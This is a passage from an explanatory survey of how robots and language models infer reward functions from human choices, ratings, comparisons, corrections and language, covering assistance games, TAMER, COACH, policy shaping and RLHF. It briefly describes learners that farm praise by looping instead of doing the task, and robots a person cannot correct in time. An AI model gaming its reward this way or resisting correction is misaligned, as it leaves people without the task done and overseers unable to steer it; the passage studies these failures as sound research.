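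In their example, a cook wants soup but her robot believes she wants salad. On the second turn she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot doesn't realize that she wants soup. A pedagogic robot reasons that a cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps her make soup. She does the same thing in both cases, so here the difference does come from the robot's interpretation.

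Fisac and colleagues also simulated a kitchen with four recipes and measured how often the pair made the right one.

| How reliably the person chooses | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large unless the person is very erratic. But the person and the robot both change between the columns, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed. The simulated person also knows what the robot believes, whereas a real cook would have to guess.

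There may also be more than one equilibrium. Suppose the cook can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The blue button can mean the blue object, but it can also mean the red one if the cook and the robot both expect that. Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to settle on the more obvious convention, and that a robot would need to do the same.

Finding an equilibrium takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that one planner can choose actions for both players, and that it needs to track only the current situation and the robot's belief. However, the planner has to search through every rule that assigns the human an action for each possible reward function. With three actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules, and each can be paired with any of the robot's three actions.

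Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues avoid most of this computation in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The human knows the reward function, so the planner can calculate her best action directly from a plan for the robot and only has to search over the robot's three actions. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works with imperfect people, as long as their choices depend on Q.

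Some of the resulting behaviour served only to signal what the person wanted. In one game, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, because a sandwich has none. If she wants a sandwich, she waits, because adding any ingredient might suggest soup, though waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone.

Even so, these methods are too slow for large problems. Planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems stays fast as they grow.

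### When a literal learner can't be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which the four steps of the recursion are enough and the calculation takes little compute. They also prove that a literal learner's belief can have an upper limit, which is the strongest argument so far for the pedagogic view.

The ceiling appears when an action is optimal under two goals. Suppose the learner starts with belief b in the true goal, under which k actions are equally good, and 1 − b in another goal, under which m actions are equally good. A perfectly rational literal person picks at random among the best actions for her goal. If she takes an action that is optimal under both, the learner's belief in the true goal becomes:

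m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

This is always below 1 if the learner began with any doubt. Assuming she is more rational can't raise it further, because a literal human has no reason to prefer one optimal action to another.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. For the low shape, both remaining blocks go at the side, and for the tall shape, one goes at the side and one on top. The person places a block and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns the team 1 point and each wrong one loses it 1 point.

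If she wants the low shape, only the side works, so k is 1. If she wants the tall shape, either place works, so m is 2. When she places her block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the low shape is at most 2b / (1 + b). If b is 1/2, this bound is 2/3, the same as for the walker on the pavement.

If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and the robot puts its own block on top, completing the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, again completing the tall shape. She wants the low shape, but no placement of her block will produce it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning the person can't correct it in time.

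A teacher who wants the tall shape has a small reason to place her block on top rather than at the side. If she places it on top, the literal robot becomes certain of her goal and will almost always add the side block. If she places it at the side, the robot is slightly less certain and slightly more likely to put its own block there too. A perfectly rational teacher always acts on this small difference, so she places her block at the side only when she wants the low shape. A pedagogic robot that sees a block at the side can then be certain that she wants the low shape, whatever it believed before.

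Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn this reasoning into an algorithm:

1. For each goal, find the actions that a literal person would take.
2. For each of the person's actions, calculate what a literal robot would believe after seeing it.
3. Calculate how that robot would respond, assuming that it sometimes picks a worse action.
4. For each goal, find the person's best actions given those responses.
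5. Check that no action is best for two goals, and that none of these actions costs the team any reward.

If the check succeeds, each of these actions stands for one goal, and the robot acts as though the person had told it the goal. The computing time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The robot in step 3 has to make occasional mistakes, because otherwise, when b is below 1/3, it would complete the tall shape whatever she did, and she would have no reason to prefer either place.

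Games that pass the check are called action-separable. In these games, one round of teaching gives an optimal solution to the whole game, because the team earns as much reward as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. The office supplies game fails the check. It has only three possible demonstrations for infinitely many values of θ, and the human gives up some reward to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work games in which one action fits several goals.

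Their method can also help choose between conventions, because it starts from what a literal person would do. This works for the blocks, where the top is never right for the low shape. It wouldn't help with the coloured buttons if they are useful only for signalling, because a literal person would press either at random and the recursion would have no initial preference to amplify.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method without human participants, by calculating the robot's updated belief for starting beliefs as low as 1% and for different values of β. The table applies their formulas to four starting beliefs, with the imagined robot's own β set to 1.

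| Starting belief in the low shape | Literal robot, at most | Pedagogic robot, person's β = 5 | Pedagogic robot, person's β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 93% | over 99% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | over 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% | 86% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In each row, the pedagogic robot's belief approaches 100% as β rises, but in the last row it does so very slowly. With a starting belief of 1%, a person who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.017 points by choosing the top. She would need a β of about 270 to act on that difference reliably enough for the robot's belief in the low shape to reach one half. By comparison, the owner choosing between two cleaning orders almost never made a mistake at β = 5.

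The pedagogic robot is much easier to correct when it is moderately wrong, but a person can correct it from any starting belief only if she teaches with superhuman precision. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the extra responsiveness is worth having even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate.

### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a simplified version of Minecraft. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The player and the assistant both earn a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

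An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. The AssistanceZero algorithm uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves and choose what the assistant does. With a simulated player, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158. The best version trained with the standard method built 7%.

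Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the player for training the assistant. Two of them only tried to maximise reward, and one of these approximated Boltzmann choice. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes when people finished 25%. Assistants trained with them did worst. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a combination called piKL, which plans ahead but favours the actions the recorded people would have taken.

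This model of the player stays fixed while the assistant trains. The simulated player doesn't adjust its behaviour to what it expects the assistant to infer, so there is no recursion. Any teaching the assistant learned to interpret came from the recordings, half of which showed people building with an experienced player as their helper. AssistanceZero therefore supports the assistance game as a way to train a helper, but it doesn't test the pedagogic equilibrium.

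Sixteen people then built houses with different helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper was rated 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. But breaking a wrong block is also part of building the house, so the person may not have been trying to teach.

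*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model assistants and, like Laidlaw and colleagues, fixes the model of the user in advance, while *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms with which the human and the assistant both learn near-optimal policies over repeated interactions. The second approach is closer to the original game, in which a person can start to rely on a signal once she finds that her robot interprets it correctly.

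## Evaluative feedback: what a rating says about the reward function

The literal and pedagogic views both begin with a person's choice and ask why she made it. The third view begins with the message, and each kind of message has its own rule. Metz and colleagues give all the rules the same form:

φ: m → (T, r_fb)

The measurement m is whatever the interface recorded, such as a number of stars, a sentence, or the time the person took to answer. The translation rule φ turns m into a target T, which is the behaviour the feedback is about, and a value r_fb, which is a number measuring how good that behaviour was. A target can be one action in one situation, a whole trajectory, or a feature that many trajectories share.

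Evaluative feedback is the simplest case, because the target is what the person judged and the value is her judgement. If the owner gives two stars to the way the robot wiped her oak table, the target is that trajectory and the value is 2. For stars and buttons, φ can copy the number. If she complains instead, a sentiment classifier can turn her sentence into −1, 0 or +1, but the system also has to work out which action she meant.

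This rule needs no choice set, unlike the Boltzmann model, but it doesn't specify what her number measures. Metz and colleagues put r_fb on the same scale as the reward function, which makes it natural to treat a rating as a reward. But people who say "good" may mean something else, and researchers have built learners around at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of "good"

Suppose the robot has to fetch the wood cleaner from a cupboard before it can wipe the table. Its owner says "good" as it sets off for the cupboard.

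The robot could treat her praise as a reward, so that r(s, a) = +1 for this action in this situation, and look for the policy with the highest total reward. It would then earn a point each time it set off, and could earn more by walking back and forth than by cleaning. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which learners fell into loops like this, including an experiment on rewards and punishments as communication. It also mentions successes with a prosthetic arm and a chat-room agent. For this approach to work, the trainer has to make sure that her ratings don't let the robot earn more from a loop than from doing the task.

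Alternatively, she may have praised the trip because it leads to a clean table. Her rating would then be an estimate of long-run value:

Q*(s, a) = immediate reward + the best total reward that can follow

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a learner called TAMER on the idea that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she rates it. TAMER fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts her rating of each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up ratings over time, because each one should already include the consequences. At the cupboard, it takes the action she rates highest, which is presumably taking the bottle. The predictions can be wrong in size as long as they rank the actions correctly. In two test domains, TAMER agents with human trainers reached a good policy faster than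 agents that learned by themselves.

"Good" can also mean "better than what you usually do". MacGlashan and colleagues represent this with the advantage function:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the learner's present policy. Q^π is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards, and V^π is what it can expect if it follows π from the start. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the advantage from rewards and use it to adjust the policy. The researchers' algorithm, COACH, uses the person's rating f instead:

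change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and α for the step size. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero changes nothing. If the ratings equal the advantage, the policy settles where no small change would improve it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant, E-COACH, also converges under such ratings.

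Finally, "good" can label the action as correct. Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats each label as fallible evidence about the policy the trainer has in mind. If the trainer mislabels actions with probability ε, one "good" multiplies the odds that the action is correct by (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.1, this factor is 9, so a learner that was 50% sure the action was correct would be 90% sure after one "good" and almost 99% sure after two.

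A label shows which action is right but not how much better it is than the others. To infer a reward function from labels, the learner has to find rewards under which the labelled actions would be best. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) does this by combining labels with inverse reinforcement learning. TAMER and COACH don't infer a reward function, since a model of ratings or an adjusted policy is enough to choose actions.

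### Ratings that depend on the learner's past behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people rate an action on its own merits. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing green squares. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight over the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

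The dogs' behaviour was in fact scripted. Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, then took the alright dog's detour in the third. The researchers compared how participants rated the first step of that third round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step if they had seen the dog do worse, and to criticize the same step if they hadn't. A learner that assumes a rating depends only on the action would misinterpret these ratings.

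The results don't match the advantage function exactly, though. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is doing as well as before, so its advantage is zero, but participants marked it down by 18 points on average. They may have been comparing the detour with the fast route they had been told to teach. The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence for any particular formula.

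This dependence makes it risky to pool ratings from different stages of training. Suppose kitchen spray is worth 0 to the owner, a dry cloth 0.6 and the wood cleaner 1. Switching to a dry cloth has an advantage of +0.6 when the robot always uses the spray, but −0.4 once it always uses the wood cleaner. The average is +0.1, which reflects neither the cloth's value nor her opinion of it. To use both ratings, the robot must account for what she thought it was doing when she gave each one, since she can only guess its policy from its behaviour.

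*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) shows how a learner can go wrong when it builds a reward function from such ratings. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering prohibited rooms. When a simulated teacher rated actions by their long-run advantage over the robot's current policy, far-sighted robots reached the goal but entered prohibited rooms on the way, while short-sighted robots avoided those rooms but rarely reached the goal. When the teacher instead compared each action with ideal behaviour and marked down immediate violations, far-sighted robots did well on both counts. Hsiung and colleagues attribute the difference to the robot interpreting ratings as comments on the immediate consequences of its latest action. Because the teachers were simulated, the results don't show which kind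 is more common among people.

### When the praise stops

The four meanings lead to different conclusions when a teacher stops praising something the robot has learned. Suppose the owner gives +1 each of the first ten times the robot uses the wood cleaner, then says nothing because she is satisfied. Her earlier ratings of the dry cloth averaged 0.5.

| What the robot takes "good" to mean | What it does with her silence | What it concludes |
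|---|---|---|
| A reward to maximise | Records a reward of 0 | The wood cleaner is getting worse |
| Long-run value (TAMER) | Skips the update | The wood cleaner is as good as before |
| Better than usual (COACH) | Leaves its policy unchanged | Its usual behaviour needs no correction |
| The correct action (policy shaping) | Ignores it | The wood cleaner is still almost certainly correct |

If the robot treats ratings as rewards, the wood cleaner's average falls to 0.48 after the eleventh silence, and the robot switches to the dry cloth. It abandons the right action because its owner was silent when she was happy with the result. A designer could avoid this by not counting silence as zero. Knox and Stone chose not to count it as zero because a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped because she likes the result.

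COACH has a more specific explanation for her silence. As the robot uses the wood cleaner more often, V^π rises towards the cleaner's value and the cleaner's advantage shrinks. If the only alternative is the spray, the advantage is 0.5 when the robot uses the wood cleaner half the time, 0.1 when it uses it 90% of the time, and 0 when it always does. A teacher who rates by advantage would therefore praise the robot less and less. People do give less feedback as a learner improves, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may be the cause.

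TAMER works when the trainer stops giving feedback, but it can fail when the trainer gives weaker praise. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot that had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving a rapid burst of rewards, which added up to a high rating, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed, but when the trainer gave it one more reward for staying, it drove off. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

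COACH also learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried on this robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed at the two that had to be built from simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately gave the tapering feedback that COACH is designed to handle. A trainer who praises every success equally might have found less difference between the two methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later used the same update with ratings of only −1, 0 and 1, so the feedback gives the direction of each change but not its size.

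### Learning from withheld feedback

Ignoring silence is safe, but it can waste information. Dog trainers who use treats and no scolding still tell the dog something when they keep the treat in their pocket. Loftin and colleagues therefore model how often a trainer says nothing. In their model, she first decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks it was correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The chance of silence is then:

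P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The two rates describe her training strategy. The table shows how many sessions fell under each strategy in two of the researchers' online studies. The last column gives the result of their formulas for a learner that starts with a 50% belief that its action is correct and then receives no feedback, assuming ε is 0.1 and each μ is either 0.1 or 0.9.

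| Strategy | Sessions | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Belief after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and punishes | 93 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Mostly praises | 125 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Mostly punishes | 6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% |
| Rarely responds | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

Metz and colleagues mention that a system could interpret silence as tacit agreement. That interpretation was reasonable for the vacuum cleaner's owner, who could only press stop. But when people could also give praise, silence clearly signaled approval in only 6 of 227 sessions. In more than half of the sessions, it suggested that the learner had made a mistake.

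Loftin and colleagues' first algorithm, SABL, must be given the trainer's strategy in advance. Their second, I-SABL, estimates it during training. For instance, if a trainer has said nothing about several actions that her other feedback shows to be correct, she probably doesn't praise much, so her silence about other actions is weaker evidence that they are wrong. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) reported that both algorithms learned a simple task from real users faster than algorithms that treated feedback as numbers.

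However, neither rate in the model depends on how well the learner is already doing. Suppose the robot has classed the satisfied owner as someone who mostly praises. Each "good" multiplies the odds that the wood cleaner is correct by 9, and each silence divides them by about 4.6. After ten praises and fifteen silences, the robot would think the wood cleaner was probably wrong. It could avoid this by revising its estimate of how often she praises, but the model has no term for the actual reason she is silent, that she thinks the lesson is over.

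### Choosing between two trajectories

A comparison is also evaluative feedback. In Metz and colleagues' notation, its target contains two trajectories instead of one, and its value is a relation: better, worse or equal. To turn this into rewards, the learner can use the Bradley–Terry model, which for two stretches of behaviour σ₁ and σ₂ is:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(σ₁) − R(σ₂)]))

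R(σ) is the sum of the rewards collected during σ. The learner adjusts its reward function until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

Summed reward ignores how each clip starts and ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a crash is imminent but the car escapes with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its clip, so the first clip has the higher sum, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

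Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, it is:

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [R(σ) + V*(end)]

V* is the highest total reward an agent could still collect from a given situation. The scraping car started in a terrible position and did as well as it could from there, so its regret is zero. The other car has positive regret because it gave up a good position. The regret-based model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with minus the regret in place of R(σ).

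The experiment comparing the two models showed people pairs of short clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants first learned these values, shown as dollars, and practised driving. The final dataset had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model had a prediction error of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the option a person chose.

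Regret described the choices better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. With few choices to learn from, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With enough data, both models produced near-optimal policies, but the summed-reward model depended on a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it did worse than moving at random. The regret model, though, makes the demanding assumption that people can recognise a good decision. Participants had practised for this task, but an untrained rater may not be able to recognise one in an unfamiliar field.

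Preferences based on regret can also reveal things that preferences based on summed reward can't. Suppose a robot can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble that wins w points half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking only if w is above 10. Someone who judges by summed reward, and never makes a mistake, will prefer a win to playing safe and playing safe to a loss, whether w is 9 or 11, so the robot can't learn from her choices whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble when w is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe option when w is 9.

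In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study the case where people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by summed reward. The learner then estimates the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the advantage used in COACH but computed for the optimal policy instead of the learner's current one. In each state, it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest, so a learner that mistakes it for a reward function still finds the right policy, often faster.

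That holds for a perfect estimate, but with a flawed one the trip to the cupboard can go wrong again. If some loop of actions has a positive total, the learner will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the learner will try to finish the task even when it should carry on. In 1,080 simulated runs, treating the estimate as a reward changed performance in 75, and these totals correctly predicted whether it helped or hurt in 73 of those 75.

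### Comparisons in language-model training

Researchers introduced TAMER, policy shaping and COACH between 2009 and 2017 and tested them on small simulated tasks and robots. Comparisons are the dominant form of feedback for language models, according to Metz and colleagues. Lambert's 2025 textbook and the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues describe the standard method, which uses Bradley–Terry scores as rewards. RLHF as practised today therefore treats a judgement as evidence of reward, not of advantage or correctness.

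This hardly matters for a single question and answer. Both answers follow the same prompt and the task ends after either one, so V*(start) cancels and V*(end) is zero. Regret and summed reward then predict the same choices, as Knox and colleagues note. A rater's changing standards cancel too, since becoming harder to please lowers both scores equally. This gives comparisons an advantage over star ratings, apart from any difference in ease.

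In a conversation, it matters whether a rating measures immediate reward or long-run value. Suppose a chatbot replies to a vague request with a clarifying question, which is useless by itself but leads to a much better answer later. A rater who thinks ahead will prefer the question to a hasty answer, so her choice reflects long-run value. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of several systems from 2022 and 2023, including ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow, trained them to choose each reply as if the conversation ended there. This would ignore later replies if the scores were rewards, but picking the highest-scoring reply each time would be correct if raters had already taken the rest of the conversation into account.

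A developer who instead adds up scores over a whole conversation could count the benefit of the clarifying question twice, once in the rating of the question and again in the rating of the better answer it leads to. The right method depends on what raters had in mind, and the evidence that they think ahead comes from the delivery van task rather than from conversations. A chatbot's thumbs-up button raises the same problem and adds another, since most users never press it.

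## Instructive and descriptive feedback: orders, demonstrations and statements about what matters

When an owner gives a robot two stars for how it wiped her oak table, the robot has to guess what would have earned five. She can be more specific by giving an order, demonstrating the job or describing what matters to her.

Metz and colleagues give instructions and descriptions the same form as ratings, changing only the target. A rating is about behaviour the robot has already produced, an instruction is about behaviour it should produce, and a description is about a feature, such as spray on oiled wood.

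### Orders and demonstrations

For an instruction, the target is the behaviour the person showed or asked for, and the value lies between 0 and 1. The learner sets the value to 1 if it assumes the behaviour is optimal, and lower if it is less confident. If the owner wiped the table with one hand while holding a phone in the other, 0.7 might be better than 1.

That number can't determine a reward function by itself, since a function that gives 1 to everything would fit it too. The learner also needs something to compare the demonstration with. One option, as in inverse reinforcement learning, is every other trajectory the person could have taken.

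In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use a simpler comparison. They pair each demonstration with a stretch of random behaviour and train the reward model, with the Bradley–Terry formula, to prefer the demonstration. In their simulations, this worked better than pairing demonstrations with other imperfect behaviour. It also assumes much less, because the owner's wiping only has to be better than moving the cloth at random. But these comparisons give the learner little information about the difference between good and excellent wiping.

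*RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, mentions that a designer can also skip the reward function and train the robot to copy the demonstration. The robot then learns a policy but not which of the demonstrator's movements mattered.

A spoken order needs an extra step, because "wipe it with the wood cleaner" doesn't specify where to start or how many strokes to make. Jeon and colleagues treat a sentence as an even mix of all the trajectories that fit it. The learner then compares the average reward of that mix with the averages for other sentences the speaker could have said. It infers that wiping with the wood cleaner is good on average, though some ways of doing it could still be terrible.

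### Two ways to read a correction

A correction improves on something the robot did. Suppose the owner sees the robot using kitchen spray, stops it, and wipes the table again with a damp cloth. The learner can treat her version as a new demonstration, the best of everything she could have done, or as a comparison, which implies only that her version was better than the robot's. Jeon and colleagues describe earlier work that used the first interpretation and point out that the second is just as natural. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses the second.

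The choice matters when a person settles for something less than ideal. Suppose the spray is worth 0 to her and the damp cloth is worth 1. The wood cleaner is worth 2 if she likes it and 0 if she hates the smell, and the robot assigns equal probability to each case.

| How the robot reads her correction | Belief that she hates the wood cleaner, β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Damp cloth is better than spray | 50% | 50% |
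| Damp cloth is the best of the three | 70% | 99% |

A reward learner that treats her correction as a comparison learns nothing from it about the wood cleaner. If the learner treats it as a demonstration, the correction is evidence that she dislikes the cleaner, since otherwise she would probably have used it. That conclusion is reasonable if the bottle was next to her but badly wrong if it was empty. Treating the correction as a comparison is therefore safer, though it discards information when she was free to use the cleaner.

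Corrections can also leave out information that a full demonstration would provide. In a small navigation example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal without walking over a rug. If a person corrects the robot's path by bending it around the rug, the robot learns about the rug but not about the goal, because every path she could have produced this way ends at the goal. If she demonstrates the whole walk, the robot also learns that the goal is worth reaching, because she could have ended the walk somewhere else.

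### Rules, constraints and feature preferences

Descriptive feedback is easiest to convert if the reward function is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Each φ measures a feature of the situation and action. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Each weight w is how much the person values that feature. A description is a statement about one or more weights, and its form determines how the learner uses it.

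| What the owner says | Kind of description | What the learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Spray is bad for oiled wood" | Value of a feature | Give spray on oiled wood a negative weight |
| "Never put spray on oiled wood" | Constraint | Reject any plan that includes it |
| "I like wood cleaner more than a damp cloth" | Feature preference | Keep one weight above the other, without fixing either |
| "A clean table is worth 5 points and each minute costs 1" | Partial reward function | Fix two weights and leave the rest open |

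Descriptions carry over to new situations because the weight applies wherever the feature occurs. If the owner buys an oiled sideboard next year, the robot can avoid spraying it without further feedback. Metz and colleagues give the example of a rule against walking over the carpet with a mop, which a robot can follow the first time it carries one. The robot could infer much less from a two-star rating, because the owner may have objected to the spray, the cloth, the noise or the time the job took.

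The robot's features limit how well this transfers. If the robot has one feature for spray and one for wood but none for the combination, it has to penalise all spray or all wood. It also has to be able to recognise oiled wood.

People also leave things out of partial reward functions, as Alice did when she forgot the vase. The owner's points system doesn't mention vases either. Jeon and colleagues avoid reading a written reward function literally. They treat it as a choice among possible reward functions, each standing for the behaviour it would produce. If the owner's points system produces good behaviour in a kitchen without vases, the robot can infer that she likes this behaviour. It should remain unsure how much vases matter, because reward functions that value them highly would have produced the same behaviour there.

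Reward models can be trained on descriptive feedback with mostly existing methods. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains the reward model on descriptions by reducing the squared error between its prediction and the stated value, as it does for ratings. For feature preferences, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula. But its descriptions came from an algorithm that grouped similar situations and actions and labelled each group with its average reward. People wouldn't describe a cluster of a simulated walking robot's joint angles in words, so these experiments test how descriptions are converted for training but not the language people would use to give them.

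### From a message to reward weights

People who can type freely mix these kinds of feedback. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, designed a learner that can use all of them. It splits each message into a sentiment, ζ, which is a number for how positive the message is, and a list of features, f, that the sentiment is about. Where the features come from depends on the kind of message (the paper calls instructive messages "imperative"):

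- After an evaluative message such as "good job", they are the features of what the learner just did.
- After an imperative message such as "you should have gone to the living room", they are the features of the action it refers to.
- After a descriptive message such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", they are the features named in the message.

A linear regression then connects the sentiment to the weights:

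ζ = f · w + noise

The learner starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights and updates it after every message to favor weights that explain the sentiments. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the data are opinions about features instead of choices.

Suppose a learner collecting coloured shapes picks up a pink square when a blue circle was available in the top left corner. The teacher cares only about colour, and likes blue and dislikes pink. The table compares the three kinds of feedback using the regression with Sumers and colleagues' settings, in which each weight has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Each message has a sentiment of 10 or −10, spread evenly over the features it refers to.

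| Message | Pink | Square | Blue | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad move" | −9.6 | −9.6 | 0 | 0 |
| "Top left would have been better" | 0 | 0 | +9.6 | +9.6 |
| "Pink is bad" | −9.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three messages are true and concern the same mistake, but they lead to different behaviour when the learner next sees a pink circle. It avoids the circle after "bad move" or "pink is bad", but picks it up after "top left would have been better", because half the credit for the blue circle went to circles in general. When the learner sees a blue square, it wrongly avoids the square after "bad move", and has learned nothing about its value after "pink is bad".

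"Pink is bad" also leaves the learner less uncertain than "bad move" does. It reduces the standard deviation of the pink weight from 5 to 0.7, while "bad move" reduces it only to 3.6, because the teacher might have been objecting to the square shape. More evaluations can resolve this ambiguity if the learner's behaviour varies enough. If it later collects a blue square and the teacher says "great", with a sentiment of 10, the regression returns the weight for squares to exactly 0 and attributes the earlier criticism entirely to pink.

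### What teachers typed in a collecting game

Sumers and colleagues tested the method in a game much like this example. They first recruited 208 people online and put them in pairs. In each pair, one person steered a robot through ten levels, collecting objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Each level lasted eight seconds, which was only enough time to reach one of the four corners. The other person could see what the objects were worth and sent feedback by chat after each level.

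The pairs produced 1,040 messages. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%, with some episodes containing more than one kind. These percentages are approximate because an imperfect classifier sorted the messages. The researchers think orders were rare because spelling out the best set of objects is harder than describing what makes an object good. A task with one obvious right action, such as opening a particular door, might well produce more orders.

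Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to evaluations as their learners improved, but the trend reversed on the sixth level, where learners scored poorly. The mix of feedback therefore depends on how well the learner is doing. A designer who collects feedback only on a competent robot will probably see fewer descriptions than an owner would give while the robot is still learning.

The researchers then built three artificial learners. The literal learner applied the regression as described, using word lists to find features and standard software to measure sentiment. It did poorly on messages like "pink circles". Because such a message contains no word of praise, the software scores it as neutral, and the regression gives pink circles a value near zero.

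The pragmatic learner added two assumptions about how people talk. It gave neutral messages a positive sentiment of 15, because a teacher who mentions pink circles is probably recommending them. After each message, it lowered the weight of every feature the message didn't mention, on the assumption that a teacher would mention whatever was important.

These assumptions are slightly pedagogic, since they treat the teacher as choosing her words to be useful. But they are fixed shortcuts, and the learner doesn't work out what she would have said under each possible reward function. The second assumption suits "pink is good" but makes less sense after "pink is bad", when it would also lower the weight for blue. Negative descriptions were rare in the game, so this probably did little damage.

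The third learner was a small neural network that predicted the reward weights directly from the words of a message and the features of the learner's latest behaviour. The researchers trained it on 388 episodes from the human pairs. They expanded this data by swapping colours and shapes in both the messages and the game, so that each episode could represent 36 different reward functions.

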